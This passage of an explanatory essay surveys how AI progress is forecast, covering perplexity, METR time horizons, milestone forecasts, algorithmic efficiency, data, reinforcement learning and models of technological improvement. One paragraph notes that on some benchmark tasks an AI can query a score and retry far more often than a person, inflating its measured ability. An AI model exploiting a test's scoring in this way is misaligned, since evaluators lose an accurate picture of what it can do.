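Erdil doubts that there is a suitable trend to extrapolate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a line that has been straight for years will often stay straight for another year or two, but they object that nobody knows what AI will be able to do when the line reaches a given height. They make this argument in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

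Their example is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability p to each possible next token. Over a text of N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ log p(actual next token)

A perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is the exponential of this score, and is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Developers have used perplexity for years because it improves steadily as models get bigger. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, nobody could have worked out in advance which perplexity goes with which level of chess skill.

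OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since published the company's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. On its main test set, log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was choosing between 2.5 options on average and the later model between 2.1. Nobody could guess the difference in ability from those two numbers, and Pachocki agrees that it was not at all clear beforehand what would appear at which value. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

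Perplexity also fails to measure some kinds of progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length, and Pachocki himself says that this greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The score then improved sharply in 2026, so OpenAI's trend line hasn't been straight, though Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, suspects that its shape comes partly from how OpenAI measured perplexity.

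No model can reduce its prediction error to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low the error can go. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach that limit, but he expects each small gain to bring a larger jump in ability. A forecaster who took the flattening to mean that AI had stalled could therefore be completely wrong.

The time horizon is much better in this respect, because its units are hours of human work, but it still has to be translated into other abilities. On METR's kind of task, the best models can do work that takes a person well over a day. Yet MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cites findings that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Those projects are closer to Erdil's milestone than any benchmark available in April 2025, when he wrote that none captured the ability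 to automate remote work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's data on its own research work and finds that, between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the trend implied.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses METR's measurements to forecast when an Automated Coder, an AI that can take over a company's programming, will arrive. Longterm Wiki reproduces a critique of the group's model, apparently by a METR researcher who built a simpler version. One setting controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, and changing it can move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. With the series and the milestone both fixed, that range is wider than the one produced by all the slopes in METR's data. The critique recommends measuring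 uplift, or how much AI speeds up the people who use it, instead. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added uplift and revenue to its evidence, and the forecasts became only slightly earlier.

### How far apart are the milestones?

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several warnings from November 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people, or that someone or something will overthrow the government. These forecasts are about different events, and either could happen without the other.

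The milestones forecasters date most often also differ considerably. The table includes forecasts from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the same group's November revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a forum post from around the start of 2025, gives one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives another, along with forecasts from experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

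| Milestone | What counts as arrival | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Month-long task | AI succeeds half the time on METR-style tasks that take a person 167 hours | January 2027 to February 2028, on METR's January 2026 slopes |
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, early 2026) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
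| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| All remote work | AI has fully automated jobs that people can do remotely | About 2045 (Erdil's median, April 2025) |
| AGI, by share of the economy | AI can replace people cost-effectively in over 95% of economic activity, including new jobs | Hard to imagine before the end of 2028, even with fast progress (the forum post) |
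| AGI, by occupation | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

The 17 or 18 years between the month-long task and Erdil's date needn't reflect a disagreement. AI could do month-long programming tasks whose results a computer can check in 2027, and still be unable to run a sales team in 2040. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also puts two milestones far apart. It forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, but it gives just under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

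But the difference between Lifland and colleagues and Erdil is mostly a real disagreement, since both forecasts concern roughly the same work. Lifland and colleagues give about even odds that AI will be able to do all of it before 2028, while Erdil gave full automation a 30% chance by 2035. Some of the gap comes from what they mean by automation. Lifland and colleagues mean an AI that could do any of these jobs, perhaps running in a single company's data centre. Erdil means that AI is actually doing them all, which takes enough chips for the whole world's remote work. Erdil's forecast is also a year and a half older, and Nvidia has since grown faster than he expected. Neither explanation applies to the expert panel's 2050 date, which is for a level of ability and was given in 2026, although the panel's test is demanding because AI must outperform strong professionals in every occupation.

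In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch tried to remove the problem by plotting many forecasters, including Kokotajlo and Erdil, under one definition, which it concedes is a stretch for some of them. People who forecast the same thing from the same evidence can be quite close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, while Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. Both were responding to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Mother Jones notes that this finding is about well-specified tests and that the most important evidence was redacted.

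Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how the milestones relate to each other. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research first, and then to improve so quickly that the rest of white-collar work follows within months or a few years. Erdil thinks a researcher's job is about as hard to automate as remote work in general, and that more thinking would achieve little without more experimental compute and data. If he is right, a forecast for the Automated Coder is of little use in predicting when AI will do everyone else's job.

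## What separate research efforts lie behind AI progress?

Erdil's forecast depends on AI progress having several inputs, any of which can run short. AI companies work on four main ones: they buy chips and connect them into clusters, research better training methods, collect or generate better data, and train models further on purpose-built tasks after the first phase of training.

### Chips and clusters

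Chips are the most expensive of the four. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Mostly, other companies design and make the chips and build the data centres, so an AI company can make progress this way just by spending more.

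The gains are unusually predictable. In the first phase, pre-training, a language model learns to predict text, and its loss (the prediction error that log-perplexity measures) falls smoothly as training compute grows. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a range of small models and found that the loss L followed

L = 1.9 + A · C^(−α)

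Here C is training compute, A is a constant, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. For a modern design, α was 0.093, so ten times as much compute cut the removable part of the loss by 19%.

Most research compute goes to experiments rather than to training the models that customers use. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. One reason is that small experiments can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many new methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The supply of chips therefore also affects how many new training methods a company can test.

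### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers and engineers inside the AI companies do most of this work. Cunningham and colleagues report that total staff at the leading companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025, and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model. Forecasters usually measure the results as algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a company needs a third as much training compute as a year earlier to reach the same ability. Most estimates also include gains from better data, because forecasters can rarely separate these from algorithmic gains using public information about past models.

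The rate makes a large difference over a few years. Over five years, improving 3x a year cuts the compute needed by a factor of 243, while improving 10x a year cuts it by a factor of 100,000.

Most estimates come from lists of past models. A 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and the 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues both fitted equations to such lists, and Ho and colleagues did the same with their capability scores. In 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and gave his best guess. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers progress from the cost of running openly available models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses records from NanoGPT, a contest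 to train a small language model as fast as possible.

| Source | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x (95% interval 1.5x to 64x) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3.5x, or 3x in Epoch AI's list |
| Ho and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks | 6x (range 1x to 50x) |
| Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10x (80% interval 2x to 50x) |
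| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | About 60x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running costs of open models | 3x |
| Gundlach | Small models, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x |

Three of the sources in the table agree on about 3x, but one measures the cost of running models and the other two measure the cost of training them, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The 2024 figure leaves out everything after pre-training, which is one reason Ho's newer guess is higher. The 2024 paper also assumed all companies have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false, and that correcting for it could lower the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

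Ho and colleagues got very different results depending on which models they used to work out how much compute helps. They assumed that

capability = k · log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4x a year. The Llama 3.1 models gave a k of 0.12 and a gain of 20x, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

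Catching up is also easier than reaching a level first. Once a large model exists, a company can train a small one on its output, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the large model's ability and needed only 3% of its training compute. The usual calculation includes the small model's compute but not the large model's, so distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency. But it does little to help anyone build a model better than the large one. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

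A few unusual models can distort the catch-up method too. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Ho's guess that efficiency improves 10x a year looks suspicious for another reason. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho himself says their designs don't look different enough to explain that.

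### Taking the innovations out again

To find out how much each innovation contributed to these gains, Gundlach and colleagues started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

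| Modern part | Older part | Compute saved by the modern part |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Cosine schedule for the size of training steps | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05x |

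Even these modest savings overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues put back the older version of every part except the adjustment rule, the model needed only 1.33 times as much compute, compared with the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate results. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. With generous allowances from other studies for innovations they couldn't test, the total saving was less than 100x. Ho's 2024 paper had estimated 22,000x for 2012 to 2023.

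Most of the missing gain appeared in larger models. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one token at a time, was the leading design before the transformer arrived in 2017. A modern transformer was less than 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at the smallest sizes, but 26 times as efficient with roughly 30 times more compute.

The loss formula explains why. The compute needed to bring the removable loss down to a level ℓ is proportional to ℓ^(−1/α). Since α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, the ratio between them is proportional to

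ℓ^(−(1/0.067 − 1/0.093)) ≈ ℓ^(−4.2)

Halving the removable loss therefore makes the transformer's advantage about 18 times as large. The innovations since 2017 had no comparable effect, because a transformer with the older parts had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's.

A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also matters more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave a rule for dividing extra compute between the two. With 100 times the compute, a company following it would make the model 29 times bigger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, which means roughly ten times each for the same increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this correction reduces the compute needed by nearly a factor of ten at the scale of today's largest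 models.

Extending these results to the largest models of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930x. In both versions, these two changes account for about nine-tenths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the finding as a gain of about 1.5x a year for small models and 2.5x for the largest ones.

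If this is right, chips and training methods are not separate efforts. The transformer was a single invention, but companies got more out of it for years because they kept training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that grow larger but keep the same design. The series would appear to show algorithmic progress of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary transformers. So a forecaster can't assume that researchers would sustain a historical rate of 3x a year if training compute stopped growing.

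The evidence for this is still thin. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, but the conclusion is about models trained with around 10²³ operations. If the true difference between the two values of α is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning. According to Ho, models improved a lot in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale can't explain. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

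### Data

Engineers at the AI companies filter text from the web and use existing models to write more. Outside firms pay people to write and label examples. One such firm, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025, and Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs. That is much less than they spend on chips.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2, trained mainly on unselected web pages, with Alibaba's later model Qwen3, trained on huge amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark tests for that. Some of the measured gain in efficiency therefore comes from training models on the kinds of material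 that benchmarks test.

An experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, supports part of this. It compares two kinds of upgrade. One replaces GPT-2's design and training methods with those of OLMo-2, a much newer open model. The other replaces the kind of data GPT-2 learned from, web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, with a 2025 collection that covers far more of the internet and uses trained classifiers to pick out useful pages. The better data made more difference, but the article calls it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

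Gundlach and colleagues couldn't have found this effect, because they trained all their models on the same dataset. They cite a study in which one new dataset made training ten times as efficient, but the same study found that most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. A single better dataset is therefore probably not enough to explain a gain of thousands of times, and Ho suspects that both data and scale contributed a lot.

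### Training after the first phase

After pre-training, companies train the model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project with tests that check whether a bug has been fixed. Companies build or buy these environments, and the cost is part of the billions they spend on data.

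This training can produce large gains quickly. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and maths benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pre-training compute. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates miss such gains because they measure only how well a model predicts text.

The two phases also differ in which abilities they improve. Becker suggests that pre-training "lifts all boats", since it uses text about almost everything. Later training helps mainly with the kinds of problem a company has built environments for, because what models learn only partly carries over to other tasks. Building environments for every kind of work would be too expensive. AI as a whole might then improve with a doubling time of, say, six months, while companies add extra progress in a few chosen fields. They have started with software and AI research, where Becker thinks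 their spending achieves the most, and could turn to other fields later.

METR tests mostly software tasks, so its trend line includes both general progress and the extra progress that comes from companies' focus on software. A field that companies have neglected may be getting only the general progress, so extending the line to that field could overstate how fast AI will improve there.

Many people think RL is also why METR's line became steeper around 2024. Becker is sceptical. He suggests that the change may instead be due to luck, to the growing resemblance between METR's tasks and the ones companies train on, or to METR's harder tasks favouring AI. In some of those harder tasks, a program gives a score on request, and an AI can try something, check the score and try again far more often than a person would.

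Luck has become a less likely explanation for the speedup as the data have grown, and the Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues searched their capability scores for a change of slope and found that the rate of progress roughly doubled in April 2024. That is a few months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which seems to count against RL as the cause. But their method isn't reliable enough to settle this, because it found a speedup 38% of the time when they tested it on artificial data that had none. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

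A computer can also score nearly all of the index's benchmarks, so the index can't rule out the resemblance to training tasks as the explanation. METR's November 2026 finding that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement fits that explanation well. So RL probably did speed up progress on easily checked tasks, as Becker accepts, but there is much less evidence of a speedup elsewhere. The boost could also be temporary. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) warned that progress might slow once companies were using all the compute they had available for RL, but Epoch AI's index showed no slowdown up to September 2026.

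### Robin Hanson's survey of AI subfields

The economist Robin Hanson produced perhaps the purest component forecast by asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts reports in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015) that most said their subfields had covered only 5 to 10% of the distance, with little sign of acceleration. At that pace, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years. But in other surveys of the time, when researchers were asked directly when human-level AI would arrive, they said in 30 or 40 years.

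Grace offers nine possible reasons for the gap. Some concern Hanson's survey, which was small and informal. He may have happened to ask people in slow subfields. Their answers also matched his own views, so they may have been agreeing with him out of politeness. Different kinds of people may have been willing to answer each of the two questions, and either question may be too hard for the answers to mean anything.

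Grace also considers people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. People who think about the steps of a project, the "inside view", usually expect to finish sooner than people who look at how long similar projects took, the "outside view". Asking for a date encourages the inside view. Hanson instead asked about past progress, which encourages the outside view and would make his survey more trustworthy.

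Another of her explanations is that researchers may have expected the completed fraction to grow exponentially without thinking of that as acceleration. If the fraction doubles every ten years, going from 10% to 100% takes 3.3 doublings and going from 5% takes 4.3. Human-level AI would therefore arrive in 33 to 43 years, and the two surveys would agree almost perfectly.

Grace's last two suggestions are that researchers had good reasons to expect acceleration which the question about the past didn't capture, and that they expected a few fast-growing subfields to produce the full range of human skills by themselves. Something like the second has happened since. Language models now answer science questions, write software, solve competition maths problems and interpret video, which used to be the work of separate subfields. Averaging the progress of all the subfields in 2015 would not have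 predicted this, because most of them turned out not to need their own solution.

Not every subfield has gone this way. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) finds that the time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system had been doubling about every 20 months, several times slower than that of language models on software. It is still an open question whether human-level AI will arrive between about 2045 and 2055, as the direct surveys expected.

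### Do abilities rise together?

If one method now drives progress in many fields, AI's abilities in those fields should improve at similar rates. METR tested this on nine benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. In mid-2025, time horizons for science questions, competition maths and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for computer use were about two years behind but growing at a similar rate. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

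But "similar" is a loose description, because a horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows fourfold. Fields that start with the same horizon could be far apart within two years. Some of the spread in doubling times is noise, since METR had only an overall score for several benchmarks and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

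The comparison also leaves out most kinds of work. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US, depend mainly on skills that these benchmarks don't test. People may also tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve. For some tasks, the time horizon isn't a useful measure. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so length had little to do with difficulty.

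Benchmark scores give a second test. Ho and colleagues checked how well their capability numbers for 179 models predicted scores on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Greg Burnham separately looked for the few underlying factors that best explain the scores and found that two accounted for most of the differences. One was general capability. He named the other "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models typically have this profile, which is strong at coding and weak at vision and maths.

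Becker would expect a strong general factor, but such a factor is weaker evidence of a common cause than it seems. Newer models usually have more compute, better data and more recent methods than older ones, so they do better on nearly everything. Even if separate teams had improved each ability by unrelated means, the scores would have risen together over time, and a single number would predict them well.

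Comparing models of a similar age is a better test because it removes much of that shared rise. Such comparisons show some specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its capability number predicted. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, where Google's Gemini models did better. This suggests that a company can push some abilities ahead of others by choosing what to train on.

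## Why do separate efforts sometimes add up to a smooth curve?

Chips, training methods, data and reinforcement learning improve at different speeds, and companies choose which abilities to work on. Even so, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon have both followed fairly straight lines for years at a time. Other technologies show the same pattern. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year on average. Farmer and Lafond point out that the reasons a technology's cost rises or falls in a given year are specific to that technology, but the long-term trends tend to be consistent.

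McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation. They treat a technology as n components, each with its own cost, which add up to the cost of the whole. A component can be a part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a forklift might do at first and a conveyor belt later. Changing one component can also change the cost of others that depend on it. In the model, people improve the technology by trial and error, and every attempt follows the same procedure:

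1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the components that depend on it. Together with the chosen component, these form a cluster.
3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total. Otherwise, go back to the old costs.

### One component

Suppose there is only one component. Its cost starts at 1, and each attempt draws a new cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the new cost is lower with probability c. When it is lower, it lands halfway between 0 and c on average, so the average gain is c/2. Multiplying the chance of a gain by its size gives the expected change per attempt:

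dc/dt ≈ −c · (c/2) = −c²/2

Here t counts attempts, not years. The equation means that 1/c rises by about one half with each attempt, so

c(t) ≈ 2/(t + 2)

The exact average cost is 1/(1 + t). The rough formula's result is up to twice as high because it assumes the cost always equals its average, but unlucky runs, where the cost is still high, improve faster than a run at the average cost. After many attempts, both formulas fall in proportion to 1/t.

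The average cost is therefore 0.1 after 9 attempts, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. Each successful attempt halves the cost on average, but successes get rarer as the cost falls. On average, there are about 0.7 successes between the 100th attempt and the 200th, and the same number between the 1,000th and the 2,000th.

### Components that depend on each other

The general result depends on two numbers. One is γ (gamma), which measures how hard it is to improve a component. The chance that a random draw has a cost below some low value x is proportional to x^γ. Halving the current cost therefore halves the chance of beating it if γ is 1, as in the example above, and reduces that chance to an eighth if γ is 3.

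The other number is d, the size of a cluster. Larger clusters are harder to improve because several random draws have to come out low at the same time. If γ is 1 and every component costs a tenth of its maximum, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time for an independent component, 2% for a cluster of two, and 0.45% for a cluster of three.

When all the clusters are the same size, the chance of success is proportional to c^(γd). The typical gain is still proportional to c, so

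dc/dt ≈ −B · c^(γd + 1)

where B is a constant. After many attempts, this gives

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The number of components, n, doesn't affect this exponent. A technology with more components takes longer to reach this rate of improvement, but then improves just as fast as one with fewer.

In real designs, components differ in how many others they affect. A component can improve through any cluster that contains it, but in the long run its rate of improvement depends on the smallest of these clusters. The component whose smallest cluster is largest improves most slowly, and eventually it limits how fast the whole technology improves. McNerney and colleagues call the size of this component's smallest cluster the design complexity, d*, and the exponent becomes 1/(γd*).

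If γd* is 3, doubling the number of attempts multiplies the cost by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, a fall of about 20%. Since a 1936 study of aircraft by T. P. Wright, researchers have found that the cost of many products falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and 20% is a typical value. The match is encouraging but doesn't confirm the model, because a suitable γ can produce almost any exponent and nobody has a good way to measure γ separately.

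A better test is whether technologies whose parts interact more improve more slowly. Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, checked this for 27 technologies that had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They had almost no engineers' maps of which parts affect which, so they counted six words that tend to appear in patents when one part causes trouble for another. The inverse of that count had a correlation of 0.56 with the rate of improvement and explained about a third of its variation. This supports the model, but the measure is crude, because one of the words, "problem", can also describe a medical scanner that is simply slow.

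### Smooth curves and staircases

Progress tends to be smoother when the remaining cost is spread across more components. Suppose a technology has 100 independent components, each making up 1% of the total cost. Each component has its own team, which tries to improve it once a month. The components have already improved so much that an attempt has only a 1% chance of success, and a success halves the component's cost on average. Together, the teams have about one success a month, and each success cuts the total cost by about 0.5%. Over a year, the total falls by about 6%, give or take 2 percentage points. The technology gets cheaper at a nearly constant rate, even though individual teams may wait years for a success.

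Now suppose that 99 of the components already cost almost nothing, and the last one makes up nearly the whole cost. All 100 teams keep working, but only one team's successes noticeably reduce the total. That team still has a 1% chance of success each month, so the expected fall over a year is still about 6%. But there is an 89% chance of no noticeable fall that year, and a 55% chance of none for five years. The average wait for a success is over eight years, and each success halves the cost on average. A chart of the total cost would show long flat stretches separated by large drops.

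The two technologies have the same expected progress and the same number of attempts, but their histories would look very different to a forecaster. In Farmer and Lafond's random walk, the typical yearly shock K, in natural logarithms, would be about 0.02 for the smooth technology and about 0.5 for the staircase. A forecaster who estimated the staircase's trend from a few years of data would probably conclude that progress had stopped, unless those years included a large drop, in which case they would expect far too much progress.

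McNerney and colleagues found both patterns when they simulated designs with seven components, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied as the slowest, and the cost fell steadily. In another, the single slowest component needed a cluster of four to improve, while the next slowest needed only two, and the cost fell in steps. In a design with two slow components, the pattern was in between.

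A single component comes to make up most of the total cost because the others get cheaper faster. If γ is 1, the cost of a component that improves through clusters of two falls as t^(−1/2), where t is the number of attempts, while the cost of one that needs clusters of four falls as t^(−1/4). Ignoring constant factors, the slow component costs ten times as much as the fast one after 10,000 attempts and a hundred times as much after 100 million. A technology can therefore improve smoothly for a long time while many components still matter, then improve in distinct steps once one of them makes up most of the cost.

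### From attempts to years

Trend lines in AI forecasts have years on the horizontal axis, but these formulas use the number of attempts. If people made the same number of attempts every year, progress would slow sharply. With an exponent of 1/3, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts in total, so a cost that halved between the end of year 1 and the end of year 8 wouldn't halve again until the end of year 64.

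To get a straight line on a logarithmic chart, the number of attempts has to grow exponentially. If the total triples every year and the exponent is 1/3, the cost falls by a factor of 3^(1/3), or 1.44, every year. Higher values of γd* give a slower but equally straight line:

| γd* | Fall in cost when attempts double | Yearly improvement if attempts triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3x |
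| 2 | 29% | 1.73x |
| 3 | 21% | 1.44x |
| 6 | 11% | 1.20x |

In general, the yearly rate at which the cost falls is the exponent multiplied by the growth rate of total attempts, with both rates in natural logarithms. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) checked this relationship for 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using cumulative production because nobody can count attempts. For solar panels, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year and the exponent was 0.380. Multiplying these gives 0.121, which matches the rate at which the price fell. The relationship held well for most of the other technologies too. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew slightly faster than that of solar panels, but the exponent was only 0.071, and costs fell by less than 4% a year.

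Cumulative totals also smooth out fluctuations in effort. A brewery that makes 20% less beer than usual one year still adds to its total, so its experience grows only a little more slowly. In the beer data that Lafond and colleagues used, the growth rate of yearly production had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, compared with under 2 for the growth rate of cumulative production.

That smoothness makes it hard to show that growing effort causes the progress. Lafond and colleagues found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly better than forecasts that extended the cost trend over time. Production had grown so steadily that the two methods usually gave similar answers. The causation may also run the other way, since lower prices lead people to buy more. Lafond and colleagues also cite a study of technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience,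 measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. In the model, a straight line requires exponentially growing effort, but the historical data only partly support this.

### Searching for the best idea

Economists developed similar models to explain a puzzle about economic growth. Over several decades, the number of industrial researchers in the US rose sharply, but the number of patents stayed roughly constant and productivity grew steadily. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) explained this by treating research as a search. In the model, the quality of each new idea for making a product is random, and firms use only the best idea found so far.

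After K ideas for a product, the chance that the next one is the best yet is about 1/K, however quality is distributed, because every idea is equally likely to be the best. If the total number of ideas grows by 5% a year, researchers add 0.05K ideas a year, each with a 1/K chance of setting a record, so each product gets 0.05 records a year. An economy with a million products would get 50,000 records every year, even though research effort doubles every 14 years.

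A constant number of records produces steady exponential growth only if each one is, on average, the same percentage improvement. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of the work, shows that this requires quality to follow a Pareto distribution. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is x^(−β), so very good ideas are rare but not vanishingly rare. Setting this chance equal to 1/K gives the typical quality of the best of K ideas:

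Z ≈ K^(1/β)

The best quality therefore grows at 1/β times the growth rate of K. If the number of ideas triples every year and β is 3, quality improves by a factor of 1.44 a year, as in the component model. The two models are the same for a single independent component, with β equal to γ if quality is one divided by cost.

The two models also produce smooth growth in the same way. In this example, a single product gets a record only once every 20 years on average, so its quality rises in steps. The economy grows steadily because it averages over a million such products.

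Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, asked whether growth really needs such a special distribution. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Ten ingredients, each of which can be in or out of a recipe, make 1,024 recipes, and 20 make more than a million. Most are useless. (The economist George Akerlof is supposed to have compared them to chicken ice cream.) But Jones showed that if the number of ingredients researchers have explored grows exponentially, the number of recipes grows so fast that the best one can improve exponentially even when excellent recipes are much rarer than in a Pareto distribution. His results for several distributions show how much depends on the frequency of very good ideas:

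| Distribution of quality | Best of K ideas grows like | If K grows exponentially | If K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Exponential growth | Faster than exponential |
| Lognormal | e^√(log K) | Slower than exponential | Faster than exponential |
| Exponential | log K | Linear growth | Exponential growth |
| Gompertz | log(log K) | Slower than linear | Linear growth |

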